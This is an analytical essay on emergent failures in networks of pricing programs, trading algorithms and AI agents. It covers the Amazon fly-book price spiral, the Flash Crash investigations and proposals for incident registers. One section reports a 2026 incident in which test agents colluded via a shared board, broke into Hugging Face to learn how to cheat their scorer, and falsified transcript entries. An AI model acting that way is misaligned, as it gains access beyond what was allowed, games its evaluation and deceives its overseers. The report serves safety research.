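# Building a science of risk in networks of autonomous algorithms: the research programme it would need

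## Why safe components can make an unsafe network

An autonomous algorithm is software that takes actions with real effects without a person approving each one. Examples include a shop's program that changes prices overnight and an AI agent, which is a program that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) to plan and use tools over several steps. Each acts for a principal, the person or organisation that put it to work. These programs form a network, whether or not anyone planned it, once the output of one becomes an input to another through a price list, a message or a shared road.

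*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation. The same is largely true of simpler programs. Such testing misses emergent failures, which are harmful outcomes that interacting components can produce even when each one meets its own specification. Some of these failures stay small, while others contribute to systemic risk, the risk that a whole system or a large part of it stops working. A case from 2011 shows a small failure whose arithmetic anyone can check.

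### The book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the two new copies for over a week and worked out the sellers' rules from the prices alone. His post, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), is preserved in the AI Incident Database. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

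Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath wanted to slightly undercut every other new copy on the page. Bordeebook's rule is harder to explain, since a seller that always charges more than its competitor should sell nothing. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have a copy and was relying on its many good reviews to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it would need a margin of about 27%. Nobody has confirmed this guess, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

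If bordeebook's price is P, profnath sets its price at 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook then raises its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, or 1.268429 × P. Each cycle raises bordeebook's price by 26.8%, and the increases compound. When Eisen first saw the pattern, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles at this rate would bring the price to about $23,698,700. The actual price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

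For any two sellers who price off each other in this way, with multipliers u and m, the price after n cycles is

P × (u × m)ⁿ

The price grows without limit if the product u × m is above 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. The same rule applies to the product of all the multipliers when more sellers form a ring, each pricing off the one before.

Testing either program alone would not reveal the runaway prices. If a rival's price stays at $100, profnath's program sets $99.83 and stops, while bordeebook's sets $127.06 and stops. Prices keep rising only when the two programs respond to each other, and the growth rate depends on both rules. With bordeebook's rule unchanged, prices would have held steady if profnath had multiplied its rival's price by about 0.787 (1 divided by 1.270589), and they would have spiralled down if it had undercut by more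 than 21.3%. Profnath's rule can also be unsafe with a different partner. If two sellers both use it, the product of their multipliers is 0.9966, and their prices halve about every 204 cycles.

How much any of this matters depends on how fast the programs reprice. From a sensible starting price of $134.97, the climb to $23.7 million takes 51 cycles. At one cycle a day, that takes about seven weeks, and someone at either firm might have looked at the listing in that time. At a tenth of a second per cycle, it takes about five seconds. The multipliers, the growth per cycle and the tipping point are the same in both cases, but at the faster speed no person can step in. Programs do trade at such speeds in some markets, and the best-known accident in one is the 2010 Flash Crash in American shares.

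On 19 April profnath's price for the book fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. UPI (2011) reported that Eisen thought an Amazon worker had probably spotted the prices and corrected them by hand. Whoever did it changed the price but left at least bordeebook's pricing rule running. By the following Tuesday, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath had dropped out and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a third seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

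The sociologist Charles Perrow supplied terms for this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear plants, chemical works and air traffic. Components are tightly coupled when a change in one quickly reaches another, leaving little slack or time to intervene. Interactive complexity means that components affect one another along paths that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. A system can have either property without the other. Perrow classes a dam as tightly coupled but simple, a university as complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant as both complex and tightly coupled. He argues that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, though other safety researchers dispute this. The two booksellers were loosely coupled at one cycle a day and would be tightly coupled at ten cycles a second, even if their rules stayed the same. Their interactive complexity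 was low, since one outsider could work out from a web page how the rules affected each other.

### Faulty parts, shared faults and bad combinations

People who investigate failures of software often run together three things that need different cures.

A component may itself be faulty. If profnath's program had dropped a decimal point and listed a $9.98 book at $998, testing that program alone would have revealed the error, and fixing the program would have ended it.

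Several components may also fail at the same moment because they share a model, a supplier, a data source or an input. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Companies were already selling pricing services to retailers on Amazon in 2011. If one of them had sent a corrupted price file to a thousand shops, all of them would have mispriced their stock on the same morning without any shop reacting to another. A backup would have helped, but only if it came from a different supplier.

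The book's price spiral is a case of harmful interaction between sound parts. Replacing either program with a perfect copy would not stop it. Only a change to the link between the programs would, such as a limit on how far a price may move, or a reference price that bordeebook takes from the fifteen used copies as well as from profnath. Real accidents can combine faults with harmful interactions, as when a corrupted input starts a self-reinforcing loop, but an investigator who doesn't distinguish the two will fix the wrong thing.

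Careful testing can miss such combinations. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, describes two ways in which a system of verified components can fail. In the first, engineers prove that the system has every property they specified, but it fails because it lacks a property nobody thought to specify. For the pair of sellers, such a property would be that the price stays within reach of what a buyer would pay. This property concerns both sellers over many days, so it has no natural place in the specification of either program. In the second, engineers show that components A and B together deliver one property, and that A and C together deliver another. When all three run together, some behaviour of C, perhaps the way it fails, disrupts the interaction between A and B, and the first property is lost even though every component meets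 its specification. Rushby notes that this is why America's aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

The Autonet, a computer network described in LibreTexts' *War Stories*, failed in the second way. The network was a tree in which a message for everybody travelled up to the root, which sent it back down every branch. The network card in each computer absorbed the signal at the end of its cable. If someone unplugged a computer and left the cable dangling, the bare end reflected the signal. The nearest node treated the reflection as a new message for everybody and passed it up to the root. The message then kept circulating as fast as the network could carry it, even though the nodes and the root were doing what their designers intended.

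### Early cases, and the complaint that they are only bugs

Computer scientists were collecting such cases well before AI agents existed. TCP, the internet's transmission protocol, has a rule called the Nagle algorithm, which reduces the number of small packets by holding each one back until the receiver has acknowledged the earlier ones. Under another rule, the receiver delays its acknowledgements in case it can send them with other data. Each rule saves traffic, but together they can leave the sender waiting for an acknowledgement while the receiver waits for more data. *Rethinking the TCP Nagle Algorithm* (Mogul and Minshall, 2001) examines this temporary "deadlock".

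In 2006, Jeffrey Mogul argued in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* that failures of this type deserved their own research field. According to a discussion thread by students at Brown University, *11/3 Reviews* (Gomez, 2009), his examples included Ethernet capture and London's Millennium Footbridge. In Ethernet capture, the computer that has just won a contest for a shared cable is more likely to win the next one. On the bridge, walkers adjusted their steps to the sway and so increased it. Rushby points out that most of Mogul's computing cases concern slow or unfair service rather than outright collapse. The cases were also anecdotal, and one of the students complained that the paper had no statistics.

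A more serious complaint was that the subject might not exist. Gomez could see no difference in principle between an emergent failure and a bug. Ants and drivers act without knowledge of the whole, he argued, but software has an author, who generally has a global view of the system. If the author fails to foresee the system's behaviour, the system is buggy. James Tavares, another student in the class, read the examples and kept thinking that someone should fix that bad design. Rushby's view is similar. He suspects that failures of this kind are probably "just unexpected" and that all of them result from ignorance of one sort or another.

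Mogul described emergent behaviour as behaviour that is not easily predictable from the components, and *A Program of Work for Understanding Emergent Behavior in Global Grid Systems* (Dabrowski and Mills, 2006) described it as behaviour that one cannot deduce directly from analysing them. These definitions make emergence depend on what the analyst knows. The book-price spiral would have been emergent on the Monday but not on the Tuesday, when Eisen found the multipliers. It seems better to define the failure by its cause, the interaction between components, so that it still counts as emergent after somebody has explained it.

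The argument from authorship is the weaker half of the complaint, because it holds only for a program with one architect. Profnath and bordeebook had no common architect. Each firm wrote or rented its own pricing rule, and nobody saw the whole system or was responsible for doing so. As Eisen says, both programs lacked a sanity check on their prices. A ceiling would have been wise, but it would only have limited the damage. With a ceiling of $1,000, the price would still have climbed to $1,000 and stayed there.

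Metastable failures in large computing services are a more serious example than a slow network. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock overloads a service, and the overload sustains itself after the shock has passed. This can happen, for instance, when customers' programs resend every request that times out, which adds to the load. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) attributes the condition to feedback loops that span individually correct components. It also claims that these failures arise when engineers combine systems that would each recover on their own, which should worry anyone who certifies components one at a time.

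### Sorting the failures of AI agents

The fullest classification of failures among AI agents so far is in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty researchers. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. The report's own experiment trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old language model, on the American convention of pulling to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each model had learned its own rule correctly. Because the experimenters chose rules that clash, the result shows that such a failure can happen but doesn't indicate how often it would.

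The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with differing goals that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. Examples include wars and depleted fisheries. In a 2024 test called GovSim, language models shared a simulated lake, pasture or pollution budget, and even the best of the fifteen models prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate when the public wants them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

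The report then lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures more or less regardless of the agents' goals:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows what another does not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training, or the choices of those who deploy agents, favours bad conduct;
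- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another set up feedback loops;
- commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises and so lose mutual gains;
- emergent agency, where harmless parts combine into something with new goals or abilities;
- multi-agent security, where having many agents opens new routes of attack.

The authors say that the list may be incomplete and that its entries overlap. Other schemes divide the subject differently. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), for example, borrows a taxonomy based on the structure of feedback in a system, with a separate type for ordinary technical faults.

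The two booksellers are hard to classify. "Conflict" technically fits, because their goals differed and both lost, since nobody buys a $23 million textbook. But it describes the case poorly, because each program only multiplied the other's price by a fixed number. "Destabilising dynamics" is closer, but the label covers both sellers whose multipliers have a product of 1.27, which raises prices by 27% a cycle, and sellers whose multipliers have a product of 0.99, which lowers them by 1% a cycle.

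A science of network risk would have to provide measurements, predictions and tested remedies, which the label alone does not. In this case, the measurements are two multipliers and the length of a cycle. The predictions must be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as the price eight days ahead or the discount at which the spiral would turn downwards. The remedies must have been tried on a working network, because plausible ones can fail. Resetting the price to $106.23, for example, looked like a cure but left the multiplier of 1.27 in place.

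Mogul called for most of this in a 2006 agenda, whose six items were a taxonomy of misbehaviours, a taxonomy of their causes, and methods of diagnosis, prediction, amelioration and testing. Nineteen years later, Hammond and colleagues had a much better taxonomy but were still calling for new ways to detect these failures, and for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. The booksellers' multipliers were easy to work out because there were only two sellers, their rules never changed and Amazon published every price. An AI agent has no fixed multiplier. Its next action depends on its instructions and on what other agents have just told it, and its principal may have good commercial reasons to keep both private.

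## Reconstructing failures that have already happened

Investigators of larger failures do what Michael Eisen did with the booksellers, but with worse data. They collect logs from participants and venues, convert the timestamps to one clock, work out which entries belong to the same actor, and compare what each actor did during the failure with what it did on ordinary days. This gives them the sequence of events. To identify a cause, they also have to establish what would have happened if one of the actors had been absent, which is hard because the event happened only once.

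### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin note in *The Flash Crash* (2016) that no news explained the fall. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 within about four minutes.

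Two American regulators investigated jointly: the CFTC, which oversees futures, and the SEC, which oversees shares. Their staffs' account, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was then worth about $50,000, and all of them trade on one electronic exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). In Eastern time, the sequence ran as follows:

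- 2:32 p.m.: In an already nervous market, the mutual fund group Waddell & Reed started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time the sale took.
- The next few minutes: High-frequency traders (automated firms that buy and sell many times a second), longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the contracts. The arbitrageurs sold shares at the same time, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
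- 2:41 to 2:44: The high-frequency traders were now selling too, and the E-mini fell about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
- 2:45: High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, in what the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.
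- 2:45:28: An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
- 2:40 to 3:00: In the stock market, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.

The 9% rule made the program sell faster when other traders traded more. Over the previous three days, traders had exchanged an average of about 5,900 E-minis a minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in about two hours and twenty minutes. Instead it sold about 35,000 in its first thirteen and a half minutes, nearly five times as fast. Contracts that high-frequency traders passed back and forth counted as volume, so their trading made the program sell faster even when no new buyer had arrived. This loop doesn't fully explain the speed, because volume over the whole of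 6 May was more than double the average.

High-frequency traders were the obvious suspects. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, could check what these firms did because they had CME's log of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each buyer and seller. The log covers about 15,000 accounts. They classed an account as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, ended its days with positions averaging no more than 5% of its trading volume, and stayed close to those positions from minute to minute. They labelled the sixteen most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers, using only data from the three days before the crash so that an account's behaviour in the crash couldn't affect its label.

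The sixteen fastest accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with current and recent prices, and tested whether the relationship changed while the price was falling. It changed for the Market Makers but hardly changed for the sixteen.

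The fastest traders seem to have traded during the crash as they did every day. On ordinary days they habitually traded just ahead of price moves. They initiated 34% of purchases at the best asking price, but 58% of the last hundred contracts bought before that price rose. Shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had recently bought. This is close to a textbook emergent failure, although the researchers don't claim that much. Because prices and holdings influence each other, they draw no causal conclusion from the way the two move together. Kirilenko and colleagues had gone further in a 2014 draft, stating that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

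### Why the cause is still disputed

The regulators blamed the combination of the large seller and a nervous market. Nanex, a company that sells market data, objected that the fund's program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, only offers that waited for a buyer. The objection mattered because a seller who waits is much less likely to push a price down. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) largely settled the point in *The Flash Crash*, using the fund's own trading records. They found that about half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

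The second suspect emerged only in 2015, when American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader based in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he means to cancel, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. According to the settlement described in CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he ran an automated spoofing program for over four hours on the day of the crash. Its orders, worth $170 million to $200 million, made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell E-minis. He admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

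It took five years to find Sarao. Two weeks after the crash, CME told the Senate Banking Committee that its staff had reviewed a period with more than 3 million system messages and found no evidence of improper activity. The trade log that Kirilenko and colleagues used would not have helped, because it contains only completed trades and Sarao barely appears in it. His program modified its orders over 81,000 times that day but traded only 81 contracts.

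Aldrich and colleagues worked from the order book instead, which lists the offers to buy and sell as well as the trades, timed to the thousandth of a second. Sarao's program kept its orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, so the researchers tested whether imbalances that deep in the book predicted later prices on a variety of sample days. They found little or no relationship, and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. The timing also weakens the case against him, because he cancelled the orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest fall began. Even so, Aldrich and colleagues concede that some trading programs may have watched the deeper levels of the book and driven slower traders out of the market as a result, a possibility that nobody can rule out after the fact.

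The same order-book study also found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, arrived later and later from about the moment the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. This complicates the usual explanation for the recovery, the five-second pause, which came only shortly before the labels. The delay may have frightened traders away, or it may just have been a by-product of frantic trading. The researchers call their observations preliminary.

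Menkveld and Yueshen look for an explanation in the structure of the market. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices of closely related assets in line across trading venues, so a seller in one venue in effect has access to buyers in all of them. If the arbitrageurs withdraw, the seller can reach only the local buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence for this as suggestive. They report in INSEAD Knowledge that prices had diverged across venues just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to fall.

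These explanations conflict only partly. The large seller may have started the fall, and the broken links between venues may explain why it went so far. The seller explanation has the best support, since two groups of researchers reached it from different data. Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he spoofed, but it is poor evidence of what the market would have done without him. To find that out, somebody would have to rerun the afternoon without his orders, which would require the rules of all the other trading programs. Those rules belong to the firms, so researchers who simulate the crash have to guess at them.

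### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The regulators published a preliminary report after twelve days and the final one after nearly five months. According to the SEC, quoted in Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the preliminary report required data on 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange for each millisecond of the day.

Fragmented records were a bigger problem than the volume of data. The E-mini trades on a single exchange whose log identifies every account, so Kirilenko and colleagues could trace 15,000 of them. American shares trade on many venues, and in 2010 each venue kept its own records, with no common identifier for customers. Investigators could see that a share had fallen to a cent, but could not easily tell whose orders had driven it there.

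Later in May 2010, the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that would follow every order for an American share or share option from entry through each change to execution or cancellation, and link it to a customer. After the final report, Daly wrote in *The Telltale Trade* that beyond this proposal and a trial of automatic trading pauses, regulators could do little to prevent flash crashes.

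The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved a detailed plan from the exchanges in November 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and stockbrokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash. The database still doesn't cover futures, so an investigator of a second Flash Crash would have to match it by hand to CME's records to follow the selling from the E-mini into shares.

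### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The second case has a much richer record, because the actors wrote down their reasoning. In July 2026, the AI developer OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

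Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The result is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

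The counts from the board are fairly firm. Roughly 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which began on 11 July. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted, so a headline that gives only the number 700 doesn't show how readily they joined. Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, but some of the 1,200 were no longer active by 11 July and never had the choice. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined. The attackers were a small minority of all the agents OpenAI launched.

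The investigators also learned the agents' motive from the transcripts. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was outside their task. One agent acted as an organiser and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this organiser.

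METR checked how complete its transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. The team estimated that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but gaps within individual transcripts lowered the share the team could see to a little over 90%. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the team reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

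OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample would have overstated the share of agents that attacked, because it left out those that saw the board and did something else. After METR objected to the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had come into contact with the board, whatever they did next.

METR doesn't know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Agents also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The falsified entries that METR found were small and obvious tests, but a better forgery would be harder to find. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

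The amount of text was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These readers made mistakes, and at one point missed a large amount of data. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the readers lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

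OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR could not question the research model because OpenAI had shut it down. One OpenAI researcher suggested that agents joined in because their training had rewarded working with other agents. This is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it.

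This incident differs from the booksellers' case, in which sound parts interacted harmfully, because an agent that knowingly leaves its task to break into a company's servers is faulty on its own. But METR found that the agents on the board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, so testing them one at a time would have understated the danger.

### From single cases to a count

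Two well-studied disasters can't show how often such failures happen. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, tried to count smaller ones. They searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for moves too quick for a person to react to. They counted a move if the price ticked in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such crashes and spikes, or about fourteen per trading day across the market.

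*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) quotes the conclusion that the findings are "consistent with an emerging ecology of competitive machines". It also quotes an "intriguing correlation" between the spread of these events and the onset of the 2008 financial collapse. Chiodo and Müller take this as a sign that interacting algorithms can reproduce the early stages of a financial crisis.

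That conclusion is hard to reach from prices alone. A price series doesn't identify the accounts that traded, so it can't be used to distinguish many programs reacting to one another from a single large order that uses up all the waiting offers in a thin market. Both produce ten quick ticks in one direction. The count also depends on the thresholds, and moves of 0.8% are more common in any volatile period, with or without algorithms. Because 2008 was extremely volatile, we would expect about the same correlation even if algorithms had played no part in the collapse. The study does establish that very fast, sizeable price moves were routine. Finding out how many of them were emergent failures would require account-level records for a sample of the 18,520, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for four trading days in May 2010.

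### What a usable record would contain

Aviation has long collected reports of near-accidents, a practice that began because of a missed warning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

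The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to the space agency NASA, which removes the names, looks for patterns and issues alerts. NASA cannot punish anyone. The aviation regulator can, but it generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often something happens, but a single good report can reveal a hazard nobody had considered.

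AI has nothing equivalent on that scale. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on press coverage, so they mostly contain events that did visible harm or made a good story. They rarely include a runaway loop that an engineer stopped after ten minutes. The details also depend on whoever wrote the story. The database's entry on the fly book is one of the few with enough raw data for a reader to catch errors in later accounts, because Eisen published the prices. Chiodo and Müller's account gives profnath's multiplier as 0.9963, but Eisen's prices show that it was 0.9983. Over the eight cycles before the peak, 0.9983 leads to the actual price of $23.7 million, while 0.9963 leads to about $23.3 million.

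METR has set out what an investigation of a misbehaving AI agent should establish. According to The Decoder, its list includes the models involved, the conditions, the safeguards in force, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether training caused the behaviour. For failures that arise between programs, a record would need some further items:

- an identifier for each program and its principal that stays the same across venues;
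- every action on a common clock, including cancelled orders and failed attempts, with an estimate of the timing error;
- the version of each program, its instructions, and the information it was receiving at the time, including any delay;
- a sample of the same programs' behaviour on ordinary days;
- the number of programs that were exposed to the same conditions and did nothing unusual;
- what stopped the event, and how much further it could have gone;
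- known gaps, and who chose the data.

A near-miss report could be much shorter, since people would be unlikely to file a long one. It might give only the programs involved, the first sign of trouble and what ended the trouble, with the logs kept in case an investigator asks for them.

Even under a scheme like aviation's, an operator whose program is caught in a loop may see only half of it, whereas a pilot usually knows what nearly happened. In its log, profnath would have seen a rival raising its price by 27% a day, and bordeebook would have seen much the same. Rival firms also have good reason not to share this information, since two sellers who exchange their pricing rules have gone some way towards fixing prices. A neutral body could collect both firms' records in confidence, as NASA does with pilots' reports, but it could combine them only if it knew that the two programs were connected.

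## Mapping connections and shared dependencies

A failure can spread through a network only along its connections, so an analyst needs to map the network before estimating its risk. The map covers both the links through which programs affect one another and the suppliers, models and data they share.

### What belongs on the map

For each link, the analyst needs to know which programs it joins, its direction and channel, and how quickly and strongly one program responds to the other. In the fly book case, two price multipliers and a daily cycle were enough to describe the links.

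Contracts and technical diagrams cover only some of the links. A firm knows which services its own program calls, but usually not which other programs read its prices. Programs can also affect one another through a shared environment, such as a price, a road or a power grid. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies that remotely switch on their customers' car chargers and appliances when demand is lowest. Each company calculates that this will be at 2 a.m., so the devices all switch on at once and demand surges. The companies have no contract with one another and exchange no messages. British suppliers already handle a similar surge when viewers put the kettle on after a popular programme, but they can prepare for it using the television schedule.

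A shared environment reduces the number of lines the analyst has to draw on the map. A thousand programs that all read and move one price form 499,500 pairs, but the analyst can draw 1,000 lines instead, one from each program to the price. The operator of the exchange, shop or grid is usually in the best position to draw them. Chiodo and Müller point out that if anyone understands how the programs interact, it is the organisations that run the platforms, markets and road networks.

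### The case for registers and licences

Among N programs, the number of possible pairs is

N(N − 1)/2

Twenty programs form 190 pairs, and when there are many programs, doubling their number roughly quadruples the pairs. Chiodo and Müller suppose that the number of unmonitored programs grows fifty-fold in five years, which would multiply the possible pairwise interactions by about 2,500.

They are also hopeful about partial measures because of the same arithmetic. They propose a register of important algorithmic systems, recording what each one is, who controls it, where it operates and how it behaves. Firms would object to revealing trade secrets, so the register could begin with only the riskiest systems, or only those that governments run. If it made 10% of systems visible, 90% would stay hidden, and the share of pairs in which both systems are hidden would fall to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.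 The register would therefore remove 19% of the hidden interactions, and one that covered 70% of systems would remove 91%.

Chiodo and Müller also propose licensing the companies or individuals who develop and deploy algorithms. A licence could require training and an exam, and a regulator could revoke it after a harmful failure. Licensing would cover people whose programs are too small for the register, and investigators would at least know whom to ask.

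The 19% figure includes every pair with at least one registered member. Only 1% of pairs have two, and in the other 18% one program is still hidden. Seeing one program may be enough to remedy a feedback loop between two, since the loop stops if either has a working cut-off. Predicting how the pair will behave takes more information, because nobody could have forecast the price of the fly book from profnath's multiplier alone.

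The sum also treats all pairs alike, although Chiodo and Müller concede that not all interactions add to the risk in the same way. Banks provide good data for testing the assumption that pairs are alike. *The missing links* (Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues, 2017) compiled statistics on 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions. In the Italian market for loans between banks, an average of 535 banks formed only 1.1% of the possible links. About 19 of the banks (3.5%) made up a tightly connected core. The average borrower took 88% of its loans from its largest lender. This pattern tended to be more pronounced in bigger markets.

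If the register picks its 10% of programs at random, it still covers 19% of links on average, whatever the shape of the network, because each link has two ends and the chance that both are hidden is about 81%. But the coverage of any one register can be far from that average. Suppose a network has 100 programs, one of which is a hub linked to the other 99, which have no links among themselves. A random register of ten programs has a one in ten chance of including the hub and so covering every link. Otherwise it covers ten of the 99 links.

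Nobody would choose a register's entries at random, so its coverage depends on which 10% it contains. Anand and colleagues compared the Italian market with an idealised pattern in which peripheral banks deal only with the core, and found mismatches equal to 22.8% of the number of links. Even if every mismatch were a link between two peripheral banks, a register of the 19 core banks would cover about 77% of the links, compared with the 7% predicted by the formula for equal pairs. A register of poorly connected volunteers would cover far less than the formula predicts. Ideally a regulator would choose the best-connected programs, but it would need the map to find them. Trading volume or the number of customers would be a reasonable initial guide.

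To map the links between programs from a list of them, an analyst would also need each entry to state what the program reads and what it can change. The analyst could then connect every program that changes a given price to every program that reads that price, without any firm having to disclose its formula.

### How central banks infer hidden lending

Bank supervisors have long worked with incomplete data on lending between banks. They often know each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but not who lent to whom. *Reconstruction methods for networks*, a 2018 review, notes that regulators seldom have complete data, in part because collecting it would raise serious privacy problems. With 535 banks, a supervisor has to infer lending across 285,690 possible links from 1,070 totals.

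Many networks of loans can fit the same lending and borrowing totals. Suppose bank A has lent 60 and bank B has lent 40, while bank C has borrowed 60 and bank D has borrowed 40. One method, maximum entropy, spreads each bank's lending as evenly as the totals allow. Another looks for the fewest loans that could produce those totals.

| Loan | Even spread | Fewest links |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 36 | 60 |
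| A to D | 24 | 0 |
| B to C | 24 | 0 |
| B to D | 16 | 40 |

If C goes bankrupt and repays nothing, and each lender can absorb a loss of 40, both lenders survive in the first network but A fails in the second. The supervisor's totals are the same in both cases.

Anand and colleagues tested seven such methods on markets where the authorities did know the true network. They gave each method only the totals and scored its reconstruction against the truth. The data were confidential, so researchers in each jurisdiction ran the code themselves and shared only the results.

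Among methods that produce a single network, which one performed best depended on the measure. The fewest-links method, which Anand had helped to develop, was generally best at identifying which banks dealt with each other. Maximum entropy and a statistical relative of it were best at recovering the sizes of the loans and at ranking banks by how much damage their failure would do. Among methods that produce a range of possible networks, one that makes links more likely between banks with higher "fitness" scores performed best on every measure.

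One of the scores favours sparse reconstructions because it counts the share of pairs that a method gets right, including pairs with no link. In Italy, a map with no links would have been right about 98.9% of pairs.

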